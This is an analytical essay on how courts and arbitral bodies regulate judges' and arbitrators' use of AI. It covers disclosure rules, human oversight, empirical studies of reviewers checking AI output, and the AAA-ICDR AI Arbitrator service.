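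Article 9.1 is also very broad. Ciarb defines an AI tool as any tool that relies on, incorporates or uses some form of AI, which covers most search engines and many word processors. No arbitrator will ask the parties' permission to run a spellchecker, so in practice she has to decide which tools to mention. Until she raises the subject, Ciarb's text works much like the Vienna one.

The parties can settle this in advance with Ciarb's template agreement, which requires the tribunal to disclose any AI tool before using it but gives the parties no veto. Since Article 9.1 applies "unless otherwise agreed", parties who sign the template have probably exchanged their right to block a tool for a right to be told about it, and they may not realise this.

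### The Philippine list

Philippine judges have much less choice. The framework requires disclosure when judges or court staff use AI to prepare court documents, and the tasks that trigger it include transcription, translation, generating citations, legal research, summarising, proofreading and redacting data. Batapa-Sigue and the Daily Tribune give nearly the same account of the minimum contents:

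- the tool, including its version
- the purpose
- how far the user relied on the tool or its output
- the degree of human oversight
- a statement that the user kept the output
- compliance with the framework
- a statement that the user bears ultimate responsibility.

The disclosure must be in plain language that the parties can understand. A litigant learns nothing new from the statement of responsibility, since the judge is responsible whether or not she writes it down. The description of oversight could also be uninformative, because a judge could use the same stock phrase in every case, such as "the undersigned reviewed all output".

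The duty to keep the output is probably the most valuable item. In *Yukos*, Russia could not find out what the tribunal's assistant had contributed and had to hire linguists to estimate it. If a judge has kept the AI's summary of a file, an investigator can compare it with her judgment and see whether she copied its mistakes. Batapa-Sigue says the output should be kept for possible inquiry, but mentions no right for the parties to see it. The saved output would also be more useful with the prompt, which SVAMC's list includes but this one does not.

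The disclosure rule may work well for judges who use approved tools but do little to expose those who use others. Judges may use only tools that the full Supreme Court has authorised, according to Batapa-Sigue. A judge who pasted a file into an unapproved chatbot cannot truthfully complete the compliance item, so she has to admit a breach, lie or leave the disclosure out. Philippine courts had been piloting AI for transcription and research for up to three years before the framework, according to Inquirer's *SC* (2026), so some habits probably formed before anyone had to disclose them.

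Proofreading is the other weak point. If judges must disclose that AI corrected their punctuation, most judgments may soon carry a disclosure, and readers will learn to skip it. A litigant would then have trouble spotting the case in which AI summarised the testimony. The item on extent of reliance is meant to help with this, but it will work only if judges describe their reliance in some detail.

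### English judges

The Judiciary of England and Wales, by contrast, tells judges in its guidance that they are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and that generative AI can be a useful secondary tool if they follow the rest of the guidance. A judge who consults a chatbot is therefore in the same position as one who reads a textbook or talks to a colleague. She must give reasons for her decision, and litigants can appeal if those reasons are bad.

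This works reasonably well for mistakes of law, because a reader can look up the cases in the judgment. It works less well for mistakes of fact. If an AI summary left out an important email and the judge did not notice, the judgment may still be coherent. The losing side will see that the judge ignored the email but will not know why. The reasons also would not reveal whether the judge had put confidential documents into a public chatbot.

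The guidance lets judges ask litigants and lawyers about their use of AI, but it has no matching procedure for a litigant who wants to ask the judge. A judge may ask an unrepresented litigant whether a chatbot helped write a document and what checks the litigant made, and may ask lawyers to confirm that they have verified AI-assisted research. Lawyers who use AI responsibly normally need not mention it, although this depends on the context.

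The English judiciary instead discloses its general practice. It publishes its guidance online, citing transparency and open justice, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary position statement is also public. A litigant can learn from these documents what judges may do, but not what her own judge did. Some judges volunteer more. Legal Cheek reports that Birss, speaking about his own use of ChatGPT, stressed that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one.

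The Civil Justice Council has recently proposed a more graded approach for people who appear in English courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) sets out the recommendations by type of document. The strictest requirement is the declaration for witnesses of fact. Experts could let AI generate or influence the substance of their reports, but would have to declare it and explain their method in enough detail for others to scrutinise the evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments, as long as a named professional took responsibility for each document. Parties would not have to tell the court which tools they used.

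The reasoning seems to be that a witness statement is valuable only if it is the witness's own account, whereas a legal argument can be judged on its merits whoever wrote it. Lewis Silkin reports that the witness declaration was the most contentious part of the consultation. The same reasoning gives a mixed answer for judges. A judge's legal analysis resembles a lawyer's argument because others can check it, but her assessment of a witness is closer to testimony, since readers have to trust that she watched the witness and formed the view herself.

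### Triggers for disclosure

Most texts that favour disclosure try to limit it to uses of AI that matter, and each leaves considerable discretion to the person deciding whether to disclose.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Possible impact on the evidence or outcome | Ciarb, Article 7.1 | How likely or how large the impact must be |
| Delegation of an express duty | Ciarb, Article 7.1 | Which duties count |
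| Use that others could see as delegation | SVAMC's draft | Whose perception counts |
| Unexpected use | SVAMC's draft, Option A | What people expect, which changes every year |
| Information from outside the record | SVAMC's final text, Guideline 7 | Whether a faulty summary of the record counts |
| Use for a listed task | Philippine framework | How to measure reliance |
| High Risk AI Use | Ciarb's long template order | The list of uses |

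Article 7 of the Ciarb guideline is in the part about the parties. The guideline has no equivalent threshold for arbitrators, only a broad invitation to consult in Article 9.1. An arbitrator could sensibly borrow the Article 7 test and tell the parties about any tool that may affect the outcome. This would be close to the AAA-ICDR guidance, which recommends disclosure where AI materially affects the process or the reasoning.

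Any disclosure test based on impact relies on the adjudicator to judge how a tool affected her own thinking. If she reads an AI summary, then reads the file and agrees with the summary, she may sincerely believe that it had no effect. But the summary may have shaped what she looked for, and a different one might have led her to notice different documents. The adjudicators whom a tool has influenced most may be the least likely to recognise it, so the test may miss the cases where the parties need disclosure.

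A list of tasks avoids this problem, because an adjudicator knows whether she asked for a translation even if she doesn't know how it affected her. But the list covers trivial uses as well as important ones. A shorter list than the Philippine one might work better. It could reasonably include summaries of evidence, legal research and drafting the reasons, and leave out proofreading.

The "unexpected use" test made some sense in 2023, when few people had experience of generative AI. But as more arbitrators use AI to summarise submissions, that use becomes expected and the test no longer gives a reason to disclose it, although a party may care about it just as much as before.

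### High Risk AI Use

Ciarb's long template order relies on the defined term "High Risk AI Use", which covers four risks: breach of privacy or confidentiality, damage to data security and integrity, the potential to materially undermine the procedure, and the potential to "assert a non-human influence on the award". Unlike the EU's high-risk category, which depends on the product's purpose, this one depends on the particular use. The same chatbot can therefore be high-risk when an arbitrator asks it about the merits, but not when she uses it to number exhibits.

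The word "materially" applies only to the risk to the procedure. Any non-human influence on the award is enough, even if it creates no danger that a court will annul the award. Read literally, this covers almost any AI tool that helps an arbitrator find or understand something. The tribunal's list of exemptions is therefore the more important of the two lists that the order leaves blank. A tribunal might exempt searching the file, transcription and language editing, for example.

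The order treats parties and tribunals differently. A party can make high-risk use of AI without waiting for permission, but it must promptly disclose the use in writing, identify the tool and the document, mark the passages that generative AI drafted, and certify that it has not leaked confidential information. If the use relates to a submission or an expert report, the other side has seven days to comment, on top of any time it has to answer the submission, followed by seven days for a reply.

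A tribunal does have to wait, and it may also have to mark AI-drafted passages. The duty to mark them falls on "any participant", and the order elsewhere refers to "the Tribunal and other participants", which suggests that the tribunal is a participant. On that reading, an arbitrator who has AI draft part of the award must show the parties exactly which part. Ciarb may not have intended this, since the sentence imposing the duty requires disclosure to the tribunal among others, but the parties could plausibly argue for it.

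### The tribunal's timetable

Suppose a tribunal wants to use AI to summarise the witness statements, and the parties have not exempted this use. The tribunal serves notice on 1 March, and one party asks for a hearing.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The tribunal serves written notice describing the specific use and naming the tool |
| 14 | 15 March | Last day for the parties' written briefs and for either party to request a telephone or video hearing |
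| 24 | 25 March | Hearing, on a date the tribunal chooses |
| 38 | 8 April | Last day for a written decision to go ahead |
| 39 | 9 April | If the tribunal has issued no decision, it must not use the tool for this purpose |

The 25 March date is only an example, because the order requires the tribunal to schedule the hearing at the earliest feasible time but sets no deadline. If the tribunal decides to go ahead, it must explain how it will eliminate or reduce the risks that the parties reasonably identified. For the witness summaries, it might promise to read every statement in full and to keep the documents on a system that does not use them for training.

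If the tribunal does not respond to objections, it may not use the tool. This default protects the parties from a tribunal that gives notice, hears objections and then uses the tool without answering them. A busy tribunal can also lose the right to use the tool by missing a deadline, because the order provides that all deadlines "shall be strictly enforced". The tribunal could presumably serve a new notice and start again, or amend the order.

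The tribunal must decide within 14 days "of the hearing", and the order gives no other starting point if nobody asks for a hearing. One reading is that the tribunal then has no deadline, which would defeat the purpose of the default. Another is that it can never validly decide, so the parties could block a tool by not requesting a hearing. The sensible solution is for a tribunal that adopts the template to add that, without a hearing, the 14 days start when the time for briefs ends. In this example, that is 15 March, so the tribunal would have until 29 March.

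The order is also hard to reconcile with the guideline it accompanies. The order allows the tribunal to use the tool after hearing a party's objection, as long as it deals with the risks, whereas under Article 9.1 it should drop the tool if the parties disagree. Because the order's first paragraph directs the tribunal to be guided by the guideline, an objecting party could argue that the timetable only determines when the tribunal may act and that Article 9.1 still determines whether it may. The tribunal would answer that the order is more specific. Both arguments are reasonable, and it would be better to settle the matter before 1 March.

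Even without a hearing, four weeks is a long time to wait for a summary that a tool can produce in minutes. The notice has to describe a specific use, so a tribunal that later finds a second use may have to repeat the process. Most tribunals would probably either put every foreseeable use into one early notice or write a generous list of exemptions. A few might decide AI isn't worth the trouble or use it without giving notice.

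### Does disclosure build trust?

Several of the texts connect disclosure with confidence in the process, but experiments from outside the law suggest that it reduces trust in whoever discloses. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, analysts and supervisors, and organisations such as investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The effect persisted across different wordings, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further, however, when a third party exposed the use.

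None of those professors or analysts had the power to decide a participant's legal rights, so the experiments can't show how much trust a judge would lose. People might be much more forgiving of a judge who used AI to transcribe a hearing than of one who used it to draft her reasons. A fall in trust is also the right result of disclosure if AI made the work less reliable.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated legal proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the litigant had a hearing and when the AI's decision was easier to interpret. The experiments did not test human judges who use AI tools, but if the findings carry over to them, a chance to comment and clear reasons may do more for perceived fairness than a notice naming the software.

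The results may also help to explain why most of the Brazilian judges who use AI never disclose it. Judges who disclose risk losing some of the public's trust, and staying silent risks more only if somebody finds out. Arbitrators are less likely to be found out, because deliberations are secret, and losing trust hurts them more, because they depend on parties and their lawyers for their next appointment. Under a rule that leaves disclosure to their discretion, arbitrators who disclose act against their own commercial interest. If Schilke and Reimann's findings apply, compulsory disclosure would not restore the lost trust, but it would at least keep candid arbitrators from being the only ones who lose it.

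## Human oversight: what checking requires and whether it works

A party who learns that a tribunal used AI still does not know whether anyone checked the output. All the main texts assign this check to a human, but oversight involves several tasks, and an adjudicator can do some well and neglect others. She might look up every case in an AI-written memorandum and then adopt its conclusion without much thought.

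### The parts of oversight

The table divides oversight into six parts and shows where three of the texts address each. The UNESCO numbers refer to the 2024 consultation draft.

| Part of oversight | Ciarb guideline | UNESCO draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence to use the tool | 3.1, 3.2 | 1.5 | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Checking sources and statements | 8.3 | 1.9, on choosing accurate systems | Article 14(4)(a), on detecting anomalies |
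| Forming an independent view | 8.2, 8.3 | 1.10 | Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias |
| Power to reject the output | Implied by 8.2 | 1.10 | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Records for a later audit | None for arbitrators | 1.7 | Article 12 |
| Personal responsibility | 3.4, 8.4 | 1.12 | Not in Article 14 |

UNESCO's final guidelines also call for meaningful human oversight, auditability and a clear allocation of responsibility, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. They seem stricter than the draft on independence. Under the draft, courts were not to rely "exclusively" on AI for decisions that could harm people's rights, whereas under the final version an automated system may not have a decisive influence, according to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. A judge who skims the file and then follows the AI's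 recommendation would meet the draft's standard but probably not the final version's.

Competence means knowing how a particular tool fails. For example, a judge may need to know that her tool misreads scanned pages, or that it sometimes attributes an invented quotation to a real case. Ciarb only encourages arbitrators to make reasonable enquiries about a tool, to the best of their ability. The EU puts more of the burden on the provider. *Article 14*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act's oversight rule, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets people understand their limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 adds that whoever deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a provider's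 full compliance with Article 14 does not ensure that judges will use the system carefully.

Article 8.3 of Ciarb's guideline advises arbitrators to verify independently that information from AI is accurate. Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment* reports that the Gujarat High Court's policy requires verification against authoritative primary sources. To check a legal citation, an arbitrator has to find the case in a reliable database, find the quotation in the case, read enough to see whether the case supports the point, and make sure no later decision has overruled it. Asking the same chatbot whether the case is real does not count. An arbitrator can check a factual statement in much the same way, by opening the page it cites. Omissions are harder to check because they come with no citation to follow.

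The same article tells arbitrators to keep their judgement free from confirmation bias "and other distortions". Elsewhere, Ciarb warns of "affirmational authority bias and cognitive inertia". It defines neither term. The first presumably means deferring to an answer because it sounds authoritative, and the second sticking with the first answer one sees. Ciarb's remedy is for arbitrators to take responsibility for the outcome and the reasons. This may make them more careful, but it doesn't help them notice an influence they are unaware of.

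Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A judge can always ignore a chatbot, but she may lack the time to work out a better answer, and being able to stop the system doesn't give her more time. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Outside some police, migration and border uses, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no such rule for courts, though a three-member tribunal could easily adopt one.

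Records let someone else find out later whether the checking took place. UNESCO's draft asked courts to ensure that their AI systems could be audited during and after use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the AI Act treats record-keeping as a separate requirement from oversight. The template agreement in Ciarb's guideline requires parties to help the tribunal reproduce an AI output, including by disclosing their prompts, but the guideline does not require arbitrators to keep their own prompts.

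Article 8.4 of Ciarb's guideline makes an arbitrator responsible for all aspects of an award, whatever help she had from AI. Article 3.4, however, lets the tribunal and the parties agree in writing that using AI will reduce a participant's responsibility. Article 8.4 has no such exception and deals specifically with awards, so it should probably prevail, but Ciarb could have made this clear. Gujarat's policy rules out such an agreement, because a judge's responsibility for her orders "cannot be delegated, shared with, or diminished by" AI. In practice, responsibility mostly means the adjudicator may face discipline, removal or damage to her reputation, since many legal systems protect judges and arbitrators from being sued over their decisions.

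### Approved tools, pilots and a steering group

A judge can't find out how often a chatbot makes mistakes by trying it for an hour, but a court administration can test a tool on hundreds of documents before any judge relies on it. England and Wales has gone furthest in building this kind of institutional oversight. The judiciary's guidance covers how individual judges should use a tool, while the position statement that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued on 9 October 2026 is mainly for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools judges get.

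Judges may use only approved tools. Rose reports that these must keep data in the UK, have enterprise-level data protection and have web access switched off. Switching off web access helps protect confidential documents, but it stops the tool from looking up cases online, so the judge has to check its citations elsewhere.

The lead judge for AI chairs the central steering group, which assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. This protects judicial independence, because the government is also developing tools for judges. The Ministry of Justice plans to trial AI assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, Scottish Legal News reports. The state prosecutes nearly all of those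 cases, so a judge-led group is better placed than a ministry to approve such a tool.

The judiciary began with lower-risk uses. Its pilots covered summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work, and tested how much human checking each tool needed. Yet the statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, whatever the task. Read literally, this means that a judge who uses an AI transcript of a five-hour hearing must listen to the whole recording. Most judges will presumably check only the passages that matter, which is sensible but falls short of the requirement.

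The Judicial College offers judges training sessions and written guidance on AI. The 2025 update to the judges' guidance explains where to report an accidental disclosure of private information to a public AI tool, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). A log of AI errors, both those judges caught and those parties found later, would help the steering group learn whether the review works.

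Other bodies have made similar proposals. According to Marval, UNESCO's final guidelines recommend periodic assessments of how judges use AI. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe call for tools tailored to judicial work and deployed under public control. Arbitration has few bodies that could do the same. The ICC examines draft awards, but neither it nor most other institutions approve the software arbitrators use. In a case that no institution administers, the arbitrator can rely only on her own judgement.

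### Two federal court orders in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions containing errors that AI had helped to produce, although both judges had review procedures. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer pointed out that the judge's opinion attributed invented quotations to real cases and misreported the outcomes of others. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on declarations that were not in the record.

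The judges gave their explanations in October letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who published them. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts went out by mistake before the usual review.

By the judges' own account, nobody had completed a careful review, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether such a review catches AI errors. The failure was in office procedure, which allowed a draft to reach the public docket without anyone confirming that the checks had taken place.

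Neals replaced his unwritten ban on AI research and drafting with a written one. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff print the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. Reading the printed cases would have exposed the errors in Neals's opinion, but it would have helped less with Wingate's order, where the main errors concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk could catch those errors, but only by comparing the draft with the record.

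The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary, circulated interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, shortly after the two withdrawals. A task force had been set up earlier that year, so the guidance was not simply a reaction to the withdrawals. It warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, recommends independent verification of all AI-generated content and encourages courts to write their own policies. This fits Ferrari, Narang and Chien's (2025) description of the US judiciary's approach to AI as cautious and fragmented, partly because its governance is decentralised.

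### How well reviewers catch AI mistakes

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of review in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They worked with judges and court attorneys in Los Angeles on debt-collection cases. Most of the debtors never respond, so the creditor asks for a default judgment and court staff check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements.

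Human review without AI missed many errors. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case and must verify more than a dozen requirements.

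The team built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations or tables, and confirms that they appear in the original documents before writing a recommendation. The reviewer sees "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation and the highlighted source.

Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. The study also measured how accurate the assistant was by itself:

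| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

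Most of the improvement seems to have come from the assistant. Students working with it scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six requirements and two points lower on the seventh, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also rejected some correct recommendations and accepted some wrong ones on points that unaided students got right.

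The students were new to this work, and they had more than twice as long per case as court staff do. Court staff might catch more errors because they are experienced, or fewer because they have only four minutes. The tasks also suited the tool. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which a person can verify an answer faster than produce one. Finding the date of a last payment is a good example, unlike judging whether a witness told the truth, because the date takes a while to find in 55 pages but only seconds to confirm.

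The form of the output also affects how well people check it. The Los Angeles researchers cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Other studies they cite found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, whereas explanations that point to evidence can reduce this. A judge may therefore be better off with a tool that points her to the relevant text than with one that explains its reasoning persuasively.

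### Judges and risk scores

Long before judges had chatbots, American courts gave them scores that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. Most of the tools that produce these scores use fairly simple statistics on facts such as age and criminal record. The main evidence on how real judges respond to a machine's advice comes from these tools, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews it.

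The first randomised trial in a working court tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score used in pretrial decisions, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. However, their rates of wrongly predicting that someone would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Judges might have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70% figure does not by itself show deference.

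Observational studies found somewhat larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 of them reported lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63, where 1 means no effect) and reoffending (0.85) after courts adopted risk assessment tools. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the trial deserves more weight.

Judges often overrode the scores, and this didn't always improve their decisions. In Virginia, judges' departures from the algorithm's sentencing advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

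Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. In Virginia, the algorithm's recommendations even became less influential over time. This is reassuring about risk scores, but it may not apply to language models, which the review largely leaves out. A risk score gives an experienced judge a single number on a question where she already has firm habits. A chatbot can summarize the facts, make an argument and draft the reasons, so it has many more ways to influence her.

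### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, yet the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person assigned to check the tool, while the agency that bought it and the company that sold it escape much of the blame.

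Public reactions lend some support to the second criticism. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants and partly in some other groups. A court could therefore make an AI system look fair by adding a judge who approves everything. However, the participants rated descriptions of decisions, and people who had lost a real case might question more closely what the judge did.

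The evidence on Green's first criticism is more mixed than in 2022. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's errors, and judges have not simply followed risk scores. A defender of oversight could also argue that human judges matter for reasons other than accuracy, because the public can hold them to account and they can be moved by a case the rules didn't anticipate. That is a good reason to keep judges, but it doesn't show that they can control the tools they use.

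Green does not propose removing the human, but he wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan. The public could then review their justification. England's pilots and steering group partly meet this demand because they test tools, and the checking those tools need, before wider use. But the judiciary reviews and approves its own plans, while Green wants democratic review from outside. This is difficult for courts because outside control over judges' tools could threaten the independence that the steering group protects.

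Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic research institute ZEW, shares this concern. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, he complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea". He notes that humans do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

### AI and judges on the same case

Oversight policies assume that the human is a better judge than the AI. Several researchers have tested this by giving AI models and people the same cases.

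In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not have the same effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment.

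The experiment can't settle whether the AI or the judges decided better, because it measured what influenced the decisions and had no independent way to establish which were right. Readers who think judges should apply precedent regardless of who the defendant is may conclude that the AI did better, while those who think experienced judges know when a rule produces an unjust result may prefer the judges. The experiment also involved only 31 judges, one case and a model that is now several generations old.

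Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the same tension on a larger scale, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. A court that configures a tool to "apply the law" may therefore settle in advance a question of fairness that judges normally consider in each case.

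Irish research on difficult legal questions from real cases found that language models could be persuaded to reach a particular verdict, in some instances to a remarkable extent, according to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026). The Irish Times' report on the study, *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), notes that a judge should be open to persuasion too. But the result should not depend on which side has the more skilful advocate. If a model is easier to persuade than a judge, its summary of two briefs may favour the better-written one.

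Some researchers would reverse the usual roles and have AI check the judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) suggests that AI could flag decisions that depart from normal patterns in ways that suggest bias, so that the judge can reconsider before sentencing. Its tests on written scenarios found modest gains in fairness over humans. But results differed widely between models and between runs of the same model, and the paper concluded that the models were not ready for this use.

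Research on risk scores gives equally mixed support for using a machine to check a judge. In one study of bail decisions, judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. A simulation suggested that a custom-built algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In the randomised trial, by contrast, the Public Safety Assessment made more prediction errors than the judges. The case for such a check therefore depends on the specific tool, which a court would have to test on its own cases.

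None of the experiments comparing language models with judges had a judge and a model work together. The experiments can reveal differences that might make each a useful check on the other, such as the model's attention to precedent and the judge's attention to the individual, but they don't show that a judge would decide better after seeing the model's answer. She might correct the model's rigidity, or she might give up a sound view because the model cited more cases.

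### Testing for independent judgement

Checking citations is the part of oversight with the strongest support. Each check has a right answer, a second person can repeat it, and the Los Angeles experiment suggests that reviewers do it reasonably well when the tool takes them to the source. The federal court incidents show that someone also has to make sure the check happens before the court issues a decision.

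Independent judgement is harder to test. Even if every citation in an AI memorandum is genuine and every sentence is accurate, the memorandum can still mislead by discussing the supplier's three best documents and only one of the buyer's. A judge who verified each statement would find no errors and might become more confident in the conclusion.

An experiment could measure this by giving judges the same file with an accurate AI memorandum favouring one side, an accurate one favouring the other, or no memorandum. If the judges checked every citation and their decisions still followed the memorandum, verification would not be protecting their independence. The studies of risk scores come closest to this design, but they tested the effect of a number on a narrow question. The Los Angeles study did test the effect of text, though on factual requirements that left little room for judgement.

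Until someone runs such an experiment, the best available safeguard is probably to have adjudicators form their own view before they see the AI's. In simulated criminal cases with lay participants, wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own decision than when they saw it afterwards. An adjudicator could therefore read the main documents, write a few lines on who should win and why, and only then open the AI's analysis. If she kept those lines, an auditor could later see whether the AI had changed her mind and whether she had a good reason to change it. Like Gujarat's rule on summaries, this gives up much of the time that AI could save.

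## The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator: a test of the three principles

In November 2025, AAA-ICDR became the first major arbitral institution to offer a service in which AI drafts the award. It calls the service the AI Arbitrator, although a human arbitrator reviews every draft and signs the final version. In a webinar summarised by Mayer Brown (2025), Svetlana Gitman of AAA-ICDR described it as probably the association's most exciting announcement in a hundred years.

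At launch, the service took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. By early December 2026 it also took commercial cases of the same kind, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Without live witnesses, the AI doesn't have to judge how someone behaves under questioning. But someone must still decide which to believe when a builder's written statement contradicts a client's email.

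### From filing to award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant files online, agrees to use the service and pays $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's fee. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and a case that already falls under the association's rules continues as an ordinary arbitration. A counterclaim costs another $2,500.

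The AI selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. She must disclose any conflict of interest. If a party objects to her on grounds such as bias, the association replaces her, but the AI also selects the replacement.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Each party confirms or corrects the summaries |
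| Case summary | Writes a summary of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
| Issues | Summarises the key issues for the arbitrator | The arbitrator reviews and edits them |
| Analysis | Analyses each issue | The arbitrator can give feedback |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons, any damages and a division of costs | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs |

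The association's website describes the arbitrator's work on the issues and the analysis, but the rules require her only to review the draft award. An arbitrator who skipped the earlier steps would apparently not break the rules.

The association's figures on speed are hard to reconcile. It advertises resolution times 20 to 25% faster than usual and cost savings of 35 to 45%. But Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association projects a typical low-value case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%. Under the rules, the response and three rounds of submissions take eight weeks if both sides use every deadline, and the feedback stage and five business days for the award come after that. A case could finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties filed early or the association started counting later.

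These figures came from testing, not from decided cases. The AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In early December the association's product page still listed the savings but didn't give the number of awards or an error rate.

### How AAA-ICDR built it

The association developed the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey (2025). Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that it runs on OpenAI's models. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) adds that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and that experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. "Trained" may not mean that a language model was retrained. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in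 Dispute Resolution* describes carefully written prompts and retrieval of text from defined collections, neither of which requires retraining.

In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes how he and other construction lawyers spent 2025 checking the system's outputs and the logic of each step. He says the developers acted on their comments week after week. He started as a sceptic and came to trust the tool. Pipkin sits on the association's panel of arbitrators and his article appeared on its website, so his account is useful evidence of how the testing worked but weak evidence of how often the drafts are right.

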